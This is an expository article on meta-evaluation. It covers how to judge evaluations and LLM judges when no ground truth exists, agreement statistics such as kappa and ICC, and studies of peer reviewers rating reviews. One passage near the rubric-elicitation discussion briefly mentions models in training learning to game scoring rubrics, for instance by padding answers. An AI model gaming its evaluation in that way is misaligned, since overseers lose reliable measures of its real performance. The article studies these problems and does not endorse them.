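# Judging whether an evaluation is good when there is no ground truth

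## What does it mean to evaluate an evaluation, and when is there no ground truth?

Meta-evaluation is judging how good an evaluation is, or how good the evaluator that produced it is. An evaluator, or judge, is any person, model or procedure that assigns a rating or verdict, such as a scientist who reviews a colleague's paper, a consultant who reports on whether a housing programme worked, or a program that grades essays. People act on these verdicts, so they have reason to ask how good they are. Often nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

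Suppose a scientific paper receives two reviews. Review A is long, goes through the paper section by section and catches a mistake in a formula. Review B fills half a page and argues that the paper answers a question nobody needed answered. *ProReviewer* (2026), a study of automated peer review, asked human annotators to compare pairs of anonymised reviews on four dimensions, including how actionable the advice is and how closely the criticism refers to specific parts of the paper, and to ignore length. Review A would probably win by those standards, but an editor who only has to decide whether to print the paper might learn more from Review B.

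The same question arose on a large scale at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, where organisers gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one labelled AI review and at least two human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin (0.67 points) on identifying technical errors. Respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. The survey offers no rule for weighing the benefit of catching an error against the time wasted on minor issues. It also records the opinions of volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-generated, and an author's agreement that a review identified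 errors does not show that the errors existed.

Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this judging. An LLM judge is a model that rates or compares outputs, usually from other models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies that used LLM judges in medicine alone, mostly because expert annotation is slow and expensive.

### When a correct answer exists

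Ground truth is the correct answer for an item, regardless of what any rater thinks. A gold label is the single rating that a study treats as correct, often a majority vote or an average of human ratings. The two are easy to confuse, and a case that Li and colleagues describe shows why the difference matters. One LLM judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of the experts on only 51%. The figures differ only because the researchers changed the rule for what counted as correct.

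Some questions have an answer that anyone can easily check. If a pupil writes that 17 × 24 = 408 and the teacher marks it wrong, doing the multiplication shows that the teacher made an error. We can then evaluate the teacher's marking by counting such errors.

Other questions have an answer that is hard to obtain or arrives late. Forecasts are the standard example. A drug will either fail in its larger trial or not, but a funder choosing between two advisers today can't wait for the result. Whether a long technical argument is correct can also be hard or slow to establish. *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (Scriven, 2009) retells a story about Einstein, who withdrew a paper from an American journal after the editor sent it to a reviewer without asking him. Einstein called the reviewer's criticism completely invalid, but while the paper was being prepared for publication elsewhere, the reviewer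 turned out to be right. Einstein had in effect evaluated a review, and his evaluation was wrong on a point that had a correct answer.

Other questions, such as how helpful a reply is or how good a review is, have no single right answer. Two competent people can weigh thoroughness against focus differently, and no measurement or later event will show that one of them was mistaken. Researchers use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where several ratings are reasonable under the instructions. Evaluators usually respond by adopting a proxy standard, something measurable that takes the place of the missing truth. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for example, examined whether automated reviews track the quality of papers. It built four proxies from publication, citation and review-score records, and for each proxy it used 30 papers from the high end and 30 from the low end.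 The paper states explicitly that these are noisy proxies, not ground truth.

A single evaluation usually mixes claims that can be checked now, claims that can only be checked later, and judgments that have no ground truth. Review A's point about the formula can be checked with pen and paper, while a remark that the result will not replicate can't be checked until someone attempts a replication. No later result would settle whether a paper is "not important enough for this journal."

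The marking scheme for the Thai bar examination combines a criterion that has a ground truth with one that doesn't. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-tier scale based on whether the candidate's final answer matches the official one and how good the reasoning is, from "unusable" to "very good". Examiners can check the final answer against the official one, but to grade the reasoning they have only the tier names and their own training. The regulation doesn't cover how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the statute. When some candidates did this, two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10 and a third gave them 1 or 2.

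### Reliability and validity

Without a ground truth, people tend to check reliability first, which is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it should and supports the way people use it.

Very low reliability rules out high validity, since a score that changes at random from Monday to Tuesday cannot be tracking a fixed property of the paper. But a reliable evaluation can still be invalid. Stufflebeam (1974), in *Meta-Evaluation*, an early attempt to give the subject a method, warned that a set of judges could produce reproducible findings that were still heavily biased by their own leanings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use the image of a thermometer welded to one reading, which stays the same even when the temperature changes.

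The researchers also tested whether LLM judges respond to changes in what a claim says and ignore changes in how it is worded. Seven models judged whether scientific claims in four domains went further than their evidence. The researchers then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or register and should have left the verdict alone. Others were small but changed what was claimed, for instance by turning an improvement "in this basin" into one "in all basins". Human annotators decided which way each of these edits moved the claim, so the models did not supply the answers they were scored against. The researchers chose cut-offs so that the judges kept their verdict after at least 90% of the wording edits. The judges kept it after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

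These judges would have easily passed a test of consistency alone. Even a higher consistency score would not have been reassuring, because the two rates are logically independent. A judge that returns the same verdict on everything scores 100% on consistency and zero on the other rate. The figures come from one criterion, overclaiming, and the gap might be narrower for other criteria.

Sometimes an evaluation fails because the judge is asked the wrong question, and a better judge would not fix it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment with teams of LLM agents that was meant to measure how often agents asserted something false. The judge was asked to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's error, the judge counted the report because it contained the error. Three capable judges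 made the same mistake when the researchers scored them in the original way, so their agreement did not show that the measurement was valid. The mismatch was also correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison between conditions, which did more harm than random noise would have.

### Percent agreement, correlation and kappa

Three statistics carry most of the reporting on reliability, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. Correlation measures whether their scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for what chance alone would produce:

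kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 100 items pass or fail.

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 items, so observed agreement is 90%. Expected agreement is what they would reach by chance if each still passed 90% of items but chose them at random. Both would pass an item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about failures. At least one rater failed 15 of the items, but both failed only 5 of those, so the 90% figure overstates their agreement if the purpose was to find the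 failures.

A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, the usual reference, which applies that label to values from 0.41 to 0.60 and calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These bands are conventions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) mentions 0.60 as a common industry minimum and notes that many texts ask for 0.80. The paper also has a real example of the pattern in the table. In one category, three LLM evaluators labelled nearly every answer "false", so their percent agreement was high, but their kappa was low because they did not agree on which few answers to label "true".

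Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each label is. If the ten disagreements are still evenly split but the raters agree on 45 passes and 45 fails, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80, although the raters disagree as often as before. Comparing kappas across datasets with different pass rates is therefore risky. In safety testing, where nearly every label may be "no", kappa can be low even when judges agree on almost everything. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also records raw agreement.

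A constant offset between two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation. If an expert gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never give an essay the same score and kappa is slightly negative. The judge ranks the essays in the same order as the expert, but with a pass mark of 3, it fails a candidate whom the expert passed. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested both the correlation and the agreement of 54 LLM judges with human scores, using 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of them also agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

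All three statistics compare one rater with another. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that they therefore measure consistency with a second source of labels, whereas someone choosing a judge wants accuracy against the truth. One should simply measure accuracy when the truth is known, but when it isn't, agreement may be the only thing to report, and it should be interpreted with some care.

On 15 bar examination essays, a panel of three LLM judges reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for any number of raters, while three human examiners reached 0.36. Akarajaradwong and colleagues split the result by question and found that the whole gap came from the five answers to one question, the one with the missing citation. On the other ten essays, both panels reached 0.75. On the question with the missing citation, the humans divided between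 a lenient and a strict reading of the regulation, while the models mostly favoured the lenient one. In a wider panel of 26 models, none consistently scored as the strict examiner did. The sample is tiny, but the reasoning does not depend on its size. The models' higher alpha came from favouring one of two defensible readings, and alpha cannot show whether that reading was right.

### The regress

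The word "meta-evaluation" comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who published it in 1969. Scriven recalls inventing it a little earlier, in a report for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The institute had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it could not compare them. The term is easily confused with meta-analysis, which pools the statistical results of many quantitative studies. A meta-evaluation can cover a single evaluation, even one with no numbers.

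One objection to meta-evaluation is that if evaluations need checking, so does the check. Each added evaluator either goes unchecked or needs another to check them. Stufflebeam granted that infinite regression is a fundamental part of meta-evaluation and called it a practical dilemma, but he assumed that one level of checking would be enough in most practical situations.

The same worry has returned with LLM judges. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys systems in which models rate the scores and rationales that other judges produce. *LaajMeter* (2025) objects that using one LLM to check another only moves the problem up a level and still provides no independent ground truth. The same paper treats comparison with expert annotation as the gold standard, but one could also ask how to tell whether the experts' judgments are good.

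Scriven replied to the regress in 2009 with two observations. First, each level of checking costs much less than the one before. If a programme costs $100,000, its evaluation might cost $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000. At a tenth of the price per level, the whole series of checks would never cost much more than $11,000, however long it ran. Second, the evaluator and meta-evaluator can evaluate each other, so no third evaluator is needed. In the procedure Scriven recommends, the evaluator sees a draft of the meta-evaluation and may revise the original work in response, after which the meta-evaluator may revise the critique.

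In practice this seems right. A client can accept that evaluations need checking and still stop paying for checks when another one would cost more than the mistakes it is likely to catch.

The costs shrink at each level, but nothing ensures that the errors shrink too, so the final verdict may still be unjustified. In the same article, Scriven warns that a meta-evaluator who works through a report line by line may miss that the evaluator examined the wrong thing entirely, such as the process instead of the outcome. Such an error can survive every level down to the dinner, and a guest who noticed it there would overturn every earlier verdict. Mutual checking can also miss errors, because it reveals where two people disagree but not what they both take for granted. This is presumably why Scriven prefers a "smart enemy" to a friend for the job.

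Stufflebeam defined meta-evaluation as describing an evaluation and judging it against a set of ideas about what good evaluation is, and those ideas also need some defence. *Informal logic's infinite regress* deals with a closely related problem in the theory of argument. One criterion of a good argument is that its premises are relevant, but trying to justify that criterion within the argument starts an infinite regress. The paper attributes the regress to mistaking the criterion, which is a standard for assessing the argument from outside, for one of the argument's premises. Applied to peer review, this means that someone can hold a review to the standard "criticism should be specific" without first finding a proof of that standard in the review. It does not show that specificity is the right standard. Two editors could each stop the regress at a sensible place and still rank Review A and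 Review B in opposite orders.

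## Why does the quality of an evaluation depend on its purpose and context?

An author revising a paper and an editor choosing what to print may prefer different reviews of the same paper, because they need the reviews for different things. Judging an evaluation requires deciding which criteria count, how to weigh them, and how good is good enough. All three decisions depend on what the evaluation is for.

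### Which criteria count

Programme evaluators have tried to agree on the criteria. According to EdTech Books' *Evaluation Standards and Meta-evaluation*, the effort began in 1975, when worries about the credibility of a young profession led to the founding of the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation. The committee published its first Program Evaluation Standards in 1981 and last revised them in 2011. The standards have four main headings: utility (whether the evaluation serves the people who will use it), feasibility (whether it is practical and worth its cost), propriety (whether it treats people legally and fairly), and accuracy (whether its findings are sound). The 2011 edition has a fifth, accountability, which covers how well evaluators document their work and have it checked.

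*The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001) explains that the committee defined a standard as a principle commonly agreed to by the people whose work will be judged against it. The committee wrote these standards for the United States and Canada and warned evaluators elsewhere not to adopt them uncritically, because rules on matters such as freedom of information may not apply there.

Even in North America, agreement on a published list did not produce uniform practice. In *Metaevaluation in Practice*, Cooksy and Caracelli (2009) analysed eighteen metaevaluations and concluded that the field had no common understanding of how to do one. The metaevaluators' methods ranged from letting criteria emerge while reading the material to applying the Program Evaluation Standards with a checklist. Different evaluations may call for different criteria, so this variety doesn't show that any of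 the eighteen was wrong. But a good verdict from one metaevaluator and a poor verdict from another may not be comparable, which is the problem the Urban Institute had with its housing studies.

Choosing criteria also achieves little if the evaluator ignores them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. The researchers kept each conversation and reply fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict of a judge that was following it. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies by the Gemma model and 32.2% for replies by LLaMA. Some of the failures may come from clumsy reversals, since a small model wrote the reversed criteria, but probably not most of them, since the researchers checked their quality by hand. Someone who adapts such a judge to a new purpose by rewriting its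 instructions may get much the same verdicts as before.

### How to weigh them

Suppose a city council votes in March on whether to renew a housing programme. One evaluator delivers a rigorous report in April, and another delivers a rougher one in February. Suppose also that the April report scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for usefulness to the council, while the February report scores 5 and 8. The April report comes out ahead, 7.2 to 5.9, if accuracy carries 70% of the weight and usefulness 30%, but reversing those weights puts the February report ahead, 7.1 to 4.8. Another city considering the same programme next year has no March deadline, so it would give the April report a higher score for usefulness.

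Stufflebeam (2012), in *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist*, offers a worked-out answer to the weighting problem. The checklist breaks each of the 30 standards into ten checkpoints, such as "Deliver the final report when it is needed". The metaevaluator counts how many the evaluation meets and converts the count into a rating:

| Checkpoints met | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Excellent | 4 |
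| 7–8 | Very Good | 3 |
| 5–6 | Good | 2 |
| 3–4 | Fair | 1 |
| 0–2 | Poor | 0 |

The points then add up to a score for each heading. Utility has eight standards, so its maximum score is 32 points. A score of 30 earns an overall rating of "Excellent", and a score of 22 earns "Very Good".

A strong rating on one standard can make up for a weak rating on another under the same heading, but there are four exceptions. Stufflebeam recommends failing the whole evaluation if it rates Poor on valid information, justified conclusions, communication and reporting, or responsive and inclusive orientation, which is largely about whether the evaluators assessed the needs of the people the programme serves. The first three are accuracy standards and the last is a propriety standard, so none falls under utility or feasibility.

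The April report does well under these rules, even though it reached the council after the vote. If it rates Poor on timeliness and Excellent on the other seven utility standards, it scores 28 out of 32, a "Very Good" for utility. It might not even rate Poor on timeliness, because delivering the final report on time is only one of that standard's ten checkpoints. The others cover things like interim reports and brief presentations, so an evaluator who missed only the deadline would still rate Excellent. The report would also lose a few points under feasibility, which includes honouring time commitments and informing decisions, but not enough to fail. The February report, however, fails outright if its information is poor enough.

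There is a good case for this ordering, because a council that acts on false findings may do worse than one that acts on none, and a sound report remains useful to later readers. But the checklist is meant for a final verdict on a finished evaluation, and a client who paid for advice on a particular vote could reasonably reject a report for being late. Stufflebeam's own 2001 article lists late reports among the things that go wrong in evaluations.

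Weights can also shift unintentionally. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a study of how to improve the scoring rubrics that language models write, gives an example in which a response fails the criterion for correctness but meets two criteria about style. Each extra style criterion reduces the weight of correctness, and with enough of them a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Choosing how many criteria to include therefore affects their weights, even in a checklist that gives every checkpoint one point.

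### How good is good enough

On the short form of Stufflebeam's checklist, the six-checkpoint *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist*, an evaluation must meet four of a standard's six checkpoints to be rated "Good" on that standard. The long form requires only five of ten, so an evaluation that meets exactly half the checkpoints is rated Good on the long form but Fair on the short one. The cut-offs are conventions, and raters don't always agree on whether an evaluation meets them. In a post on AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, Wingate reported low agreement among people who used the Standards as a rating tool.

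When an evaluator returns a simple verdict, we can calculate how useful a given level of performance is for a particular purpose. Suppose an LLM judge catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Two teams each run it on 10,000 outputs. One team is testing an early prototype, where half the outputs are bad, and the other is testing a finished product, where 1% are.

| | Prototype (50% bad) | Product (1% bad) |
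|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Good outputs flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4,750 / 5,250 = 90% | 95 / 1,085 = 9% |
| Bad outputs among those passed | 250 of 4,750 (5%) | 5 of 8,915 (0.06%) |

If *b* is the share of outputs that are bad, the share of flags that are right is 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*)). When bad outputs are rare, most flags are wrong, because 10% of the many good outputs far exceeds 95% of the few bad ones. For 90% of the product team's flags to be right, the judge would have to flag only about 0.1% of good outputs instead of 10%.

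The judge can still be useful to the product team. If people review every flag, they read 1,085 outputs instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 bad ones. They read about eleven outputs for each bad one they find, compared with a hundred if they picked outputs at random. The review is worth the effort if a bad output could give someone a dangerous drug dose, but probably not if it contains a typing error. If the team instead deletes every flagged output automatically, it loses 990 good outputs to remove 95 bad ones. The team can't tell whether the judge is accurate enough without knowing how common bad outputs are, what happens after a flag, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

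The example assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in both settings, but they may differ because the few errors left in a finished product are likely to be subtle. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged judge agrees less over time with the evaluation policy people intend, because users behave differently, the policy changes or new kinds of cases arrive.

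### Criteria that change during grading

In practice, people often discover their criteria while they grade, rather than deriving them all from the purpose beforehand. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Their tool, EvalGen, uses a language model to suggest criteria and write automatic checks for them. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

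Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen required them to start a new round to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun, but wanted to relax "everything" to "most" after seeing how the outputs varied. One of them also admitted giving bad marks to outputs that seemed fine, in order to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues describe the process as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. If they are right, nobody can fully specify an evaluation in advance.

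In the proper-noun case, the participants may have learned that their first rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model they were evaluating, which would defeat the purpose of evaluating it. The study can't show which happened.

Later work has confirmed that criteria change and made the second reading harder to dismiss. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for a task, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. Some of the experts' additions were clearly corrections, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output had recommended it. But the experts also went from no criteria about visual formatting to an average of 1.4 in nutrition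 and 1.8 in mathematics after seeing formatted outputs. In nutrition, their average number of criteria asking for follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Experts, lay users and models all converged on features that the outputs happened to have, and Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is drift and how much is overfitting to the examples shown. The instructions invited participants to refine or add criteria, which would have inflated the changes somewhat. The researchers advise having experts write criteria before they see any outputs and then, if the budget allows, having them check for anything they missed.

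Criteria do not always change, though. In the project that *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed, experts made no major structural changes to their criteria after using the chatbot, although they did run into usability problems. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea was repeated without the researchers' knowledge. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance, but individual ratings changed considerably. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their first score, was 0.59. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

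Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistency than drift in a particular direction. The study gave everyone the same eight qualities to rate, so it could not show whether participants would have wanted to add criteria, as Shankar's did. It suggests that people's priorities can stay the same while their scores vary. This matters for anyone who tunes a system to a single round of ratings. Zhang and colleagues used the first round to choose new AI-generated ideas, which then scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that, and no improvement remained after they corrected for this rise.

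Some researchers now build changing criteria into their methods. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during a model's training as new errors appear. Some of the added criteria guard against gaming, for instance by penalising answers that list far too much. A fixed rubric would work less well in this setting, because someone writing it before training could hardly foresee every way the model would learn to game it.

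### Does "depends on context" mean "subjective"?

Criteria, weights and cut-offs can all vary with an evaluation's purpose without making its quality a matter of opinion. The right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight, but a doctor who prescribes an adult's dose for a small child has still made a mistake. Similarly, the judge's flags are right 9% of the time in one setting and 90% in another, and both figures are facts about the setting.

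In Scriven's theory of evaluation, needs are different from wants, and people can be wrong about what they need. A child with scurvy needs vitamin C, whatever the child or the parents believe. If an evaluator establishes what people need and how well a programme meets those needs, the conclusion that the programme is good rests on evidence, as other empirical conclusions do. In the 2009 article on meta-evaluation, Scriven writes that the needs assessment is often the most important source of the relevant values, and very often the weakest point of an evaluation. Scriven also mentions work showing that trained evaluators can often spot serious flaws in a highly local evaluation without local knowledge, because all evaluations depend on a common logic. That would be hard to explain if the quality of each evaluation depended only on the views of the people involved.

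Robert Stake's "responsive evaluation", which he developed in the 1970s, starts from what happens in a programme rather than from its official goals. It answers the questions that the programme's audiences want answered and reports the different values by which people judge it a success or failure. Stake accepted less precise measurement in return for findings that people in and around the programme could use. His approach implies that an evaluator who reduces judgements based on different values to one verdict has left out something the readers needed, though it needn't imply that there are no facts about quality.

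Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln went further in *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989). They argued that an evaluation's findings are constructions that the evaluator and stakeholders create together, not reports of how things really are. The evaluator's job is to collect each group's claims, concerns and issues, put them to the other groups, and negotiate as much consensus as possible.

Their best argument against Scriven concerns whose needs count. In 1995 Stufflebeam and two colleagues examined how Teach For America, which places graduates without teaching degrees in inner-city schools, assessed its trainees. The schools badly needed more teachers, the pupils needed competent ones, and the trainees deserved a fair assessment. A higher pass mark would protect some pupils from weak teachers but leave other classes without a permanent teacher. An evaluator could document all these needs perfectly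 and still not know where to set the pass mark. Calling something a need also involves judging what counts as an acceptable life or an adequate education, and people disagree about that more than about the need for vitamin C.

An objectivist can reply that some cases are easy even if others are hard. If an assessment passes trainees at random, it serves none of these groups, and no negotiation could make it good. Consensus can also be wrong, especially when the people with most at stake, such as the pupils, are left out of the negotiation. Guba and Lincoln themselves allowed that some constructions are better informed than others and insisted that the negotiation be fair. It is hard to see how they could defend those standards if standards were only what a group happened to agree on. They could answer that fairness is a commitment people bring to the process and needs no outside justification,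 but that gives someone who doesn't share the commitment no reason to adopt it.

Scriven seems right that context alone does not make quality subjective, and the constructivists seem right that facts about needs often don't determine the weights. Stufflebeam's checklist accommodates both views. Evaluators using it are to judge outcomes against the assessed needs of the people served and, where appropriate, present alternative interpretations "based on conflicting but credible value bases". Only the first requirement belongs to a standard on which an evaluation can fail outright.

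Both camps would want evaluators to state the values behind a verdict, if only so that others can dispute them. But Mavrot, Potluka and colleagues (2024) reviewed evaluation research in five policy fields and found that evaluators often took their criteria for granted and sometimes did not state them at all.

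## How far do people agree when they judge evaluations?

People may apply the same criteria for a good evaluation differently. The most direct way to find out whether they do is to have many people judge the same evaluations. Researchers have done this with programme evaluations and peer reviews, and in both cases people disagreed too much for one person's verdict to be dependable.

### Thirty people rate ten programme evaluations

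For the doctoral dissertation *The Program Evaluation Standards Applied for Metaevaluation Purposes* (2009), Wingate recruited ten doctoral students in evaluation, ten practitioners and ten scholars. All thirty rated the same ten programme evaluations against the Program Evaluation Standards, and their agreement was uniformly low. According to slides from a webinar, *Advanced Technological Education Metaevaluation* (Wingate, 2009), the raters scored 29 standards on a five-point scale, using only documents. Wingate had reviewed 54 published metaevaluations and wanted to copy the typical approach, in which one person reads the documents and applies the Standards, rather than the ideal one.

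The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and chance)

If the variance between evaluations is 1 and the variance from raters and chance is 3, the ICC is 0.25. Averaging several people's scores raises it, because their individual deviations partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC for the average of *k* raters, where *r* is the ICC for one rater:

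ICC of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the result to be 0.80, *k* must equal 4(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is twelve raters when the ICC for one rater is 0.25.

Wingate calculated that it would take 396 raters to score the standard on conflicts of interest reliably. That implies an ICC of about 0.01 for one rater, so about 99% of the variation in those scores came from something other than differences between the evaluations. The standard on cost-effectiveness also had one of the lowest ICCs. The standards with the highest ICCs included those on analysing qualitative information and describing the evaluation's purposes and procedures, which a reader can judge from a report.

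Wingate gives much the same explanation in the AEA365 post. Raters agreed least on feasibility and propriety, which mostly concern how the evaluators carried out their work, and raters who had only the reports had to infer a lot. The Standards were also never meant as a rating tool (AEA 2010, the abstract of a conference talk on the problem).

Careful raters can produce an ICC near zero. If none of the ten reports mentioned conflicts of interest, the raters had no differences to detect, and even small variations in their scores would have pushed the ICC toward zero. But a client who pays one metaevaluator to rate an evaluation on this standard learns almost nothing about how it compares with others.

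### Peer reviews at NeurIPS

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference. In the study, 7,740 people gave 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. They included paper authors, fellow reviewers, meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers) and external reviewers who had not handled the paper. Each person gave a review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated it from −2 to 2 on whether it showed understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. Participants had volunteered and nothing depended on their scores, so they may have taken less care than they would when awarding a prize.

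The researchers measured disagreement by taking every case in which two people had scored the same two reviews and checking whether they preferred the same one. The two people preferred different reviews in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on the criterion, compared with 50% if they had scored at random. These rates exclude ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons for the overall score and more for the separate criteria.

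Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at a similar rate, 25% to 30%, so agreeing on the quality of a review seems about as hard as agreeing on the quality of a paper. In another NeurIPS experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, even co-authors disagreed 32% of the time about which of their joint papers contributed more. But Goldberg and colleagues also cite a 1994 study of medical journals in which editors agreed strongly about the quality of reviews.

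### Where the disagreement comes from

Suppose Ana gives Review A 6 points and Review B 4, while Ben gives them 4 and 2. Their scores differ only because Ben is stricter. Cara prefers Review B, giving it 5 points and Review A 3. She may have misread one of the reviews, been swayed by something irrelevant, or cared more than Ana about whether the criticism was important. Goldberg and colleagues used a different analysis for each of these possibilities.

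Strictness and leniency are forms of miscalibration. To estimate how much they matter, the researchers assumed that each score is a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the review + the evaluator's offset + remainder

Ben's offset is two points lower than Ana's. The remainder is whatever is specific to one person's evaluation of one review. With the variance in quality set at 1, the researchers estimated a variance of 0.44 for external reviewers' offsets and 1.47 for the remainder. Quality therefore accounts for about 34% of the variation in these reviewers' scores, strictness for 15% and the remainder for 50%.

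That makes the ICC for one external reviewer 0.34, so it would take eight of them to reach 0.80, or six if the organisers could correct perfectly for everyone's strictness. Authors' offsets varied considerably more than other people's (0.78). The same model fitted to paper reviews at NeurIPS 2014 implies an ICC of 0.45, so five reviewers would be needed to reach 0.80.

When two people each compare the same two reviews, differences in their strictness cancel out. Those differences don't cancel out in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. A second set of reviewer scores put two papers in the same order as the first set only 61% of the time. The scores in each ordering generally came from different people, so a weak paper with a lenient reviewer could rank above a better one.

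A judge's strictness can affect a rating more than the work being judged. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analyses 239,521 expert ratings of published biomedical papers and attributes 26% of the variation in ratings to how strict the judges were and only 18% to the papers. But the lowest rating on the scale is "Good", so the papers may not have differed much in quality.

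The first part of the score in Goldberg's model, "objective quality", is only the part on which evaluators tend to agree. If everyone overrates long reviews, the model counts the extra points as quality. Finding a shared bias like this requires an experiment.

The researchers therefore took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version that contained nothing new. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text. This increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 external reviewers to evaluate either an original or a padded review. The originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29, a difference of 0.56 points on the seven-point scale. Padding had its largest effect on the coverage score, which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale even though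 the padded reviews covered nothing more. Meta-reviewers also scored the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points. Reviewers who had worked on these papers could not take part because they had seen the originals, and padding might have less effect on people who know a paper well.

Authors had a different bias, towards reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The researchers found 418 pairs of reviews in which one author had evaluated both a review that recommended accepting the paper and one that recommended rejecting it. They used only pairs in which the reviews were similar in length and had average scores from non-authors within a point of each other. Authors still scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average.

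This was not a randomised trial, and some of the difference may be legitimate. An author knows the paper best and may notice that a hostile reviewer misread a proof when others don't. The matching also allowed the favourable reviews to be slightly better. But it would take a lot of undetected misreading to explain a gap of 1.4 points, and the other three groups' scores did not strongly favour positive reviews.

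Goldberg and colleagues use the term "subjectivity" for differences in how people turn the four criterion scores into an overall score. To measure it, they looked for the single rule that best predicted everyone's overall scores from their criterion scores. The rule could take any form, as long as raising one criterion score without changing the others never lowered the overall score. The average gap between the rule's predictions and people's actual overall scores measures subjectivity. For example, if two people give a review identical criterion scores but overall scores of 6 and 4, any single rule will predict the same overall score for both, so it will be off by at least one point on average.

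The actual gap was about 0.45 points, similar to the gap of 0.40 for reviews of papers at the same conference, after adjusting for the different scale. Separate rules for authors, reviewers and the other groups predicted no better than a shared rule, so the groups don't appear to weigh the criteria differently.

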